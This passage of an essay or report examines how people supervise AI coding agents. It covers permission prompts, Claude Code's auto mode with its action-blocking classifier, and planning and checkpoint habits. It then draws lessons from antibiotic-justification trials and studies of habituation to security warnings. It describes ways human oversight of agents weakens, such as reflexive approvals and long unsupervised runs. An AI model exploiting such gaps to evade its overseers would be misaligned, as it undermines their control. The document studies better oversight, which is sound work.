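Paying closer attention to permission prompts would not have prevented the problem with the refund report either. The agent needed permission to run a query that read two tables, and it was right to approve this because reading tables does no harm. The analyst also needed to know whether the query was the right way to add up refunds, but she could have answered every prompt correctly by considering only whether the action was safe.

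Anthropic has now handed most of these decisions to the classifier. Since 14 August 2026, Claude Code has run in "auto mode" by default for individual and team subscribers, although Hyrax notes that Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. The classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the user eventually gets a prompt if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. The classifier may let a risky action through when the user's intention is unclear. It would probably have allowed the refund script, because the script only reads data and emails three colleagues.

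This change probably reduces people's understanding very little, because clicking to approve a command takes so little thought. It may still reduce it somewhat, since people who approve each command at least see it. Balepur's students who accepted changes one file at a time knew their code better than those who accepted everything at once, but they had also known more to begin with. Auto mode may have a larger effect by letting people produce more work, which leaves them more to understand. Anthropic reports that its business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more packages of code changes. These customers chose to use it, so auto mode may not be the cause of the increase.

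People treat plans differently from individual actions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve actions by reflex. That may be true, but plans also give people more to object to, and rejecting one may be how they ask for a revision. Users usually have to articulate what is wrong with a plan when they reject it, but the roughly three in five plans they approve go ahead without their having written anything about them.

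### What changes with experience

Anthropic published a larger study of its users in February 2026, which The Greek Courier reprints as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Blockchain News gives the main figures. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next.

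Experienced users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the agent and interrupting it. This could be a better way to supervise, because someone who interrupts has noticed something and usually has to explain what they want instead. But the shift may have other explanations. A person who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, and so has less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. According to the study, manual approval was the default when the data was collected, so some of the shift may be people changing the settings to suit themselves. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

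AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* cites a study in which Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it, though the ratio probably varies a lot with the difficulty of the task. If the finding holds, the agent prompts people to articulate something more often than they choose to on their own.

Logs like these cover millions of interactions, more than any experiment in this field can, but they can't show what anyone understood. An approval looks the same whether the person checked the command, trusted the agent or was in a hurry. The logs also can't establish cause and effect, because people choose their own settings. Anthropic already has the users and software to test whether auto mode reduces understanding. It could switch auto mode on for a random half of willing users and, a week later, ask both halves a few questions about their own code.

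### Developers who plan in order to understand

Some developers plan in much more detail than their tools require. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents for about 40 minutes each on tasks from their own projects. The developers then drew diagrams of how they worked. In older studies of automation, such as autopilots, a supervisor made a plan and then translated it into commands for the machine, whereas these developers could give the agent the plan as it was. One developer usually writes down the situation, the criteria for success and what to watch out for, which is nearly a request specification.

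The clearest claim that planning helps people understand comes from the second part of Park and colleagues' research, an analysis of 102 Reddit discussions from the summer of 2026. One developer said planning had given them "a very clear understanding of how the features should work", and of the system's structure and the technical decisions it needed. Another gives the agent pseudocode, a rough version of the program in ordinary language, and has it fill in the rest because this "ensures that I know what the design of the codebase is". A third occasionally rewrites a risky part without the agent "just to keep the map in my head".

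These habits involve much more than reading and approving an agent's plan. A developer who writes pseudocode has to decide how the program will work, as people did in the experiments on attempting a task first. On the evidence so far, these developers are probably right that their methods help them.

But nobody tested them, and a developer who has just finished a long plan is likely to feel well informed whether or not the planning helped. Park and colleagues also chose the discussions with the most passages about supervision, so these developers are probably more careful than most. Plans can also leave gaps. One of the 19 developers they observed said the agent fills these by guessing, and that he discovers the guesses only when he reviews the result.

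Memory also limits what interviews can show. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 users to recall a time when an agent had let them down, before describing any failures to them. Only half described a specific failure of the kind under study, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. After the users read descriptions of the categories, at least one person reported having experienced each category. People's accounts of how they supervise agents probably have similar gaps, especially about plans they approved without much thought.

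### Checkpoints for keeping up

People who expect an agent to work for a long time sometimes add their own checkpoints. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals with long experience of AI each described a project that would take months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI, with 20 minutes for each version. The versions for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague. In them, participants specified which sources to use, what to produce and when to stop and report.

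Most of these checkpoints were meant to keep the AI from going far in the wrong direction, but four people also hoped the checkpoints would slow the AI enough for them to keep up. One asked for a daily report on what the AI had found, what it would do next and whether its view had changed. Another told it not to begin a literature review until she had approved the search criteria.

In both examples, the AI does most of the explaining. A daily report would give its reader something to understand, but she would not have to write anything, and after a few weeks she might only skim it, as people do with permission prompts. A checkpoint would test whether she was keeping up if, before opening the report, she had to write what she thought the AI had done. None of the projects ran, so the research shows what people believe they need but can't show whether it would work.

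The long specifications are more promising because some people included the method as well as the goal. The research on memory suggested that specifying a request preserves the goal but not the method. The woman with the literature review set out each step, from choosing search criteria to combining the findings, and would presumably have remembered much of it. But she did this because she did not trust the AI to work out the steps. Petridis and colleagues expect such detailed instructions to become less necessary as AI gets better at inferring what people want, so people may stop writing them.

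### Longer runs and several agents

Agents are also working for longer without stopping. According to figures from Anthropic's February study given in jc-aiwiki, an online collection of notes on AI, the typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Most work therefore still happened in short bursts, but auto mode and better models have since made long runs easier.

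Each time an agent finishes a turn, the person can comment on the work. An hour of the agent's work contains 80 such chances if turns last 45 seconds, but only one or two if they last 45 minutes. If the analyst runs four agents with 45-minute turns, they do four hours of work in an hour and stop about five times in total. At each stop, she has to judge 45 minutes of work, and she may have been thinking about something else for most of that time.

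Park's developers described this. They treated waiting as a separate stage of supervision, and several spent it on something unrelated. One planned and started another task, while another did other work or watched YouTube. The first developer was still articulating, but about a different task, so he would have had to recall his earlier request when the agent finished. Some of the developers on Reddit have an agent write notes to remind them what they were doing. Others have one agent write the plan and a second criticise it until the two agree, which can leave the person with only the original request to write.

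That request then has to cover what the analyst would otherwise have said in later turns. In a series of short turns, she could ask for refunds by category, see a table, notice an order that appeared three times and say that each refund should count once. In a single long run, she would have to foresee the problem and mention it at the start, or rely on the agent to get it right. Some developers prepare for this by listing what the agent must not change and defining in advance what counts as finished. This improves the request, and the people who write it will probably remember it, but it can't contain the decisions that the agent makes in the following 45 minutes.

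Longer runs may therefore leave people with a good memory of what they wanted but little knowledge of how they got it. No one has tested this directly. If it is true, a checkpoint should come when the agent settles on a method, rather than immediately before the first action that looks dangerous. For the refund report, that would be after the agent works out how to match refunds to products and before it writes the rest of the script. The agent could describe an order with three products and a $60 refund, then wait for the analyst to type how much the total should go up. She could answer in ten seconds, and the agent could then run the case and show her that its method adds $180.

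## Field trials of compulsory explanation outside AI

The analyst could type "$60" in ten seconds, but if she supervised agents all year, she might have to answer hundreds of such questions. The experiments with AI lasted hours or days, so they can't show whether she would still think about her answers at the end of the year. In medicine, researchers spent a year and a half having doctors justify certain prescriptions, and in computer security, researchers have studied how people respond to seeing the same warning repeatedly.

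### Doctors who had to justify an antibiotic

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics can't cure. Earlier attempts to change this mostly taught doctors the guidelines. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, Meeker and colleagues' plan for a trial, points out that teaching may not help much if doctors already know the guidelines and prescribe antibiotics anyway.

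The trial ran for 18 months in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All the clinicians received some education about the guidelines. The researchers also randomly assigned each practice to get none, some or all of three measures:

- Accountable justification: when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that didn't call for one, the records system prompted them to type a reason, which went into the patient's record.
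- Suggested alternatives: the system offered other treatments, and the clinician didn't have to write anything.
- Peer comparison: clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing with that of colleagues who had the lowest rates of unnecessary prescriptions.

The share of such visits that ended with an antibiotic fell from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent in practices with none of these measures, and from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent in those with the justification prompt. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of similar trials, reports the extra reduction as 7.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 9.1). Peer comparison also reduced prescribing reliably, but suggested alternatives did not.

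Without the comparison group, the prompt would have appeared to cut prescribing by 18 points, although prescribing would probably have fallen by 11 points anyway. In a smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent across all participants, yet none of the three interventions had a reliable effect on it. The pilot was too small to rule out a large benefit, but clinicians were evidently improving for other reasons, perhaps including the education they had all received. A company that introduces an explanation gate for all its staff and then sees fewer mistakes could easily credit the gate with an improvement that had other causes.

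Of the four requirements, the prompt in Meeker's trial is most like having to give a reason for approval, for which the memory research supported only a weak prediction. The trial shows that having to write a reason can improve people's decisions for 18 months. But the doctors probably already knew that antibiotics don't cure colds, whereas the analyst didn't know that her script counted some refunds three times. The trial also counted prescriptions and didn't judge what doctors wrote, so a doctor who typed the same phrase every time would have looked no worse than one who reconsidered each case.

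### When the requirement ended

Linder and colleagues followed the practices for another year after the measures stopped. Unnecessary prescribing rose relative to the control practices, according to Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017). By the end of the follow-up year, only the doctors who had received peer comparisons still had significantly lower rates of unnecessary prescribing than the control group, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*.

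Doctors who had spent a year and a half justifying these prescriptions therefore ended up prescribing about as many as doctors who had never had to. If writing reasons had given them a lasting habit of thinking twice, more of the benefit should have survived. The follow-up measured only what they prescribed, so they may still have remembered the guidelines. But the result is discouraging for an employer who hopes to use an explanation gate for a few months of training and then remove it. Kewenig's panel users did write clearer prompts after losing the panels, but that was in the same session.

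The effect of peer comparison can fade too. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 260,900 visits to 29 practices that had tried a teaching session and comparisons with colleagues. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 35.2 per cent of visits beforehand, 23.0 per cent while the comparisons continued, and 28.9 per cent in the 14 months after they ended, so nearly half of the improvement was lost. The study compared the same practices over time, so other changes may have contributed to the fall and the rise.

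### Thinking about a reason, or knowing that someone will read it

A doctor who has to type a reason may realise that she doesn't have a good one and cancel the prescription. Or she may know what she would write but not want colleagues to see it in the record. She may also decide not to prescribe just to avoid typing. Meeker's prompt could have worked in any of these ways, and the trial had no group whose reasons stayed private.

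The success of peer comparison suggests that social pressure can be enough. Doctors in that group did not have to write anything, yet their improvement lasted longer. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers suggested that careful prescribing may have become part of these doctors' professional self-image. The emails also told doctors how rarely their best colleagues prescribed unnecessary antibiotics, which may have changed their idea of what was normal. Writing may still have a separate benefit, but these results weaken the trial as evidence for articulation.

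*Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (Brustoloni and Villamarín Salomón, 2007) treats attention and accountability as separate problems and proposes a type of security warning for each. A polymorphic dialog keeps changing what users have to enter and delays their answer, so that they can't respond by habit. An audited dialog warns users that their answers will go to an auditor.

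*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) tested both attention and accountability in an email program where people had to decide whether to open risky attachments. Each improved people's decisions compared with ordinary warnings. But the audited version also punished people who took unjustified risks by locking them out of their email for a time. The groups were tiny, and only seven people gave their impressions of the audited version. Attention and accountability both seem able to change behaviour, but we can't tell from these tests which contributed more to Meeker's result.

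A trial with AI users could separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of being reviewed by dividing people into four groups. Half would write a reason before approving an agent's work, and half would just click to approve. A colleague would review the approvals of some people in each half. The researchers would need to test what people understood as well as what they approved.

Holding people accountable for their answers takes up someone else's time. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, consider audited dialogs unrealistic for many everyday uses, partly because auditing adds work. If a company asks for reasons that nobody reads, its staff will probably find out. Villamarín Salomón notes that people often enter whatever will dismiss a security dialog fastest, either deliberately or automatically.

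### Why people stop noticing warnings

Automatic responses come from habituation, in which people respond less to something as they encounter it repeatedly. Busse and colleagues describe experiments in which Anderson, Vance and others scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped when people saw the same warning again. The drop was smaller when the warnings changed their appearance, and a further study that followed people for a week gave similar results.

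Some of the loss therefore happens before a person makes any decision, so it can affect conscientious people as well as careless ones. A scan can't show whether someone understood a warning, but a person who barely processes one is unlikely to learn much from it. This may help explain why users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, though they may also do so because most of the commands are safe.

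The response can recover after a break, but habituation can spread to similar-looking messages. If an explanation gate appeared in the same kind of window as an agent's permission prompts, people might half ignore it even the first time.

### Making people handle the important text

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tried to counter this by making people interact with the important part of a warning. They recruited people online to review games. One game's website then displayed what looked like a Windows request to install software. The publisher was listed as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros for o's, for others.

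Several designs briefly locked the "install" option until people retyped the publisher's name, swiped the mouse across it, or waited while it was highlighted or gradually appeared. In a separate experiment, people dismissed a simple dialog as often as they could for two and a half minutes. Then a line of text that had been irrelevant until then carried an instruction to press "No" to finish early. The last two columns of the table come from *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (Bravo-Lillo, 2014).

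| Design | Installed "Miicr0s0ft" software (%) | Installed it and could not identify the publisher (%) | Noticed the new instruction immediately (%) | Typical number of earlier dialogs | Typical time on the last of these (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 61 | 51 | 14 | 54 | 1 |
| Highlight and delay | 31 | 15 | 59 | 15 | 7 |
| Highlight and gradual reveal | 34 | 25 | 56 | 15 | 7 |
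| Swipe | 36 | 26 | 58 | 17 | 5 |
| Retype | 32 | 8 | 73 | 6 | 16 |

Retyping the publisher's name clearly helped people remember it. Of the 53 people who installed the suspicious software from an ordinary dialog, only nine could pick out its publisher from a list afterwards. Of the 31 who installed it after retyping the name, 23 could, while eight could not identify the name they had just typed. Those 23 had installed the software even though they had seen the strange spelling. In earlier trial runs, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

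Retyping isn't articulation, because the words are someone else's. It can show that a person looked at the text, but not that she understood its significance. Shen and Tamkin similarly found that people who retyped an assistant's code learned no more about it than people who pasted it.

People who waited while the text was highlighted noticed the new instruction about as often as those who swiped. Those who retyped noticed it more often, but the difference from the highlight and delay was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit may come from preventing an instant click, as Buçinca's experiment with AI advice also suggested.

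These results are harder to interpret because people who had to retype the text saw far fewer dialogs than people who could click straight away. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues therefore varied how often people saw the dialog before the instruction changed. Repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change by a factor of three with an ordinary dialog, but caused no decline with the two designs that made people interact with the text.

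Busse and colleagues repeated part of this experiment and printed the original numbers beside their own:

| Share who followed the new instruction immediately (%) | After 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog, original experiment | 47 | 40 | 21 |
| Swipe, original experiment | 58 | 58 | 55 |
| Ordinary dialog, repeat | 28 | 22 | 15 |
| Swipe, repeat | 55 | 44 | 37 |

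Swiping beat the ordinary dialog at every stage in both experiments, but in the repeat people still became habituated to it. A fall from 55 to 37 per cent between groups of about 90 people is unlikely to be chance. The evidence that retyping resists habituation comes only from the original researchers, since Busse and colleagues did not test it again. The original researchers preferred swiping because, they report, people found retyping annoying and did not get much faster at it.

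All of these repetitions took place within minutes. People who swiped across a warning every working day for a year might stop reading it, just as they did with warnings they only had to click.

Busse and colleagues also tested a financial incentive in a new experiment with 1,236 people. Some earned a few cents for each safe message they opened but lost all their earnings if they opened one from an unknown sender. This reduced the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points, although nobody had to explain anything and the most anyone could lose was 50 cents. Like the students who knew that a memory test was coming, people paid more attention when they had something to gain from it.

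Japanese railway workers use a spoken version of this approach, called pointing and calling. A driver checking a signal points at it and says aloud what it shows. The usual evidence for the practice comes from simple laboratory tasks, such as pressing the correct button, rather than from trials that randomly assigned some railways or crews to use it. Like retyping, it should help people notice what is in front of them. But the driver says a set phrase about a signal he already understands, so the practice has little to do with whether people understand unfamiliar work.

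### Applying this to AI agents

The designers of these warnings knew that the danger was a false publisher name, so they could make people retype the publisher's name. When the analyst approved the refund script, nobody knew that the important detail was the number of rows the lookup returned. If the tool had made her retype the names of the tables the agent wanted to read, she would have paid close attention to something harmless.

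Once a company knows that a particular detail tends to go wrong, it could use the same approach. For example, before any new financial report goes out, the tool could make someone type in both the report's total and the payment provider's. Even after doing this many times, the person would probably notice a difference of several thousand dollars, though she might not know what caused it.

Meeker's prompt is easier to adapt, because a person can give a reason for approving almost anything. The company would probably have to keep the requirement permanently and have someone read at least some of the answers. It should also ask for reasons only rarely. The doctors saw the prompt only when they ordered an antibiotic that the diagnosis didn't call for, which may be one reason it kept working for 18 months. An agent that asked for a reason before every action would give people many more chances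 to get into the habit of ignoring the request.

A doctor could also avoid the extra typing by not prescribing the antibiotic, which was usually the right decision, whereas the analyst could avoid it only by giving up agent work that is usually fine. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues encountered this problem when a game asked for access to people's computers. Having to retype the request cut the share who granted dangerous access from 51 to 7 per cent, but it also cut the share who granted harmless access from 57 to 23 per cent.
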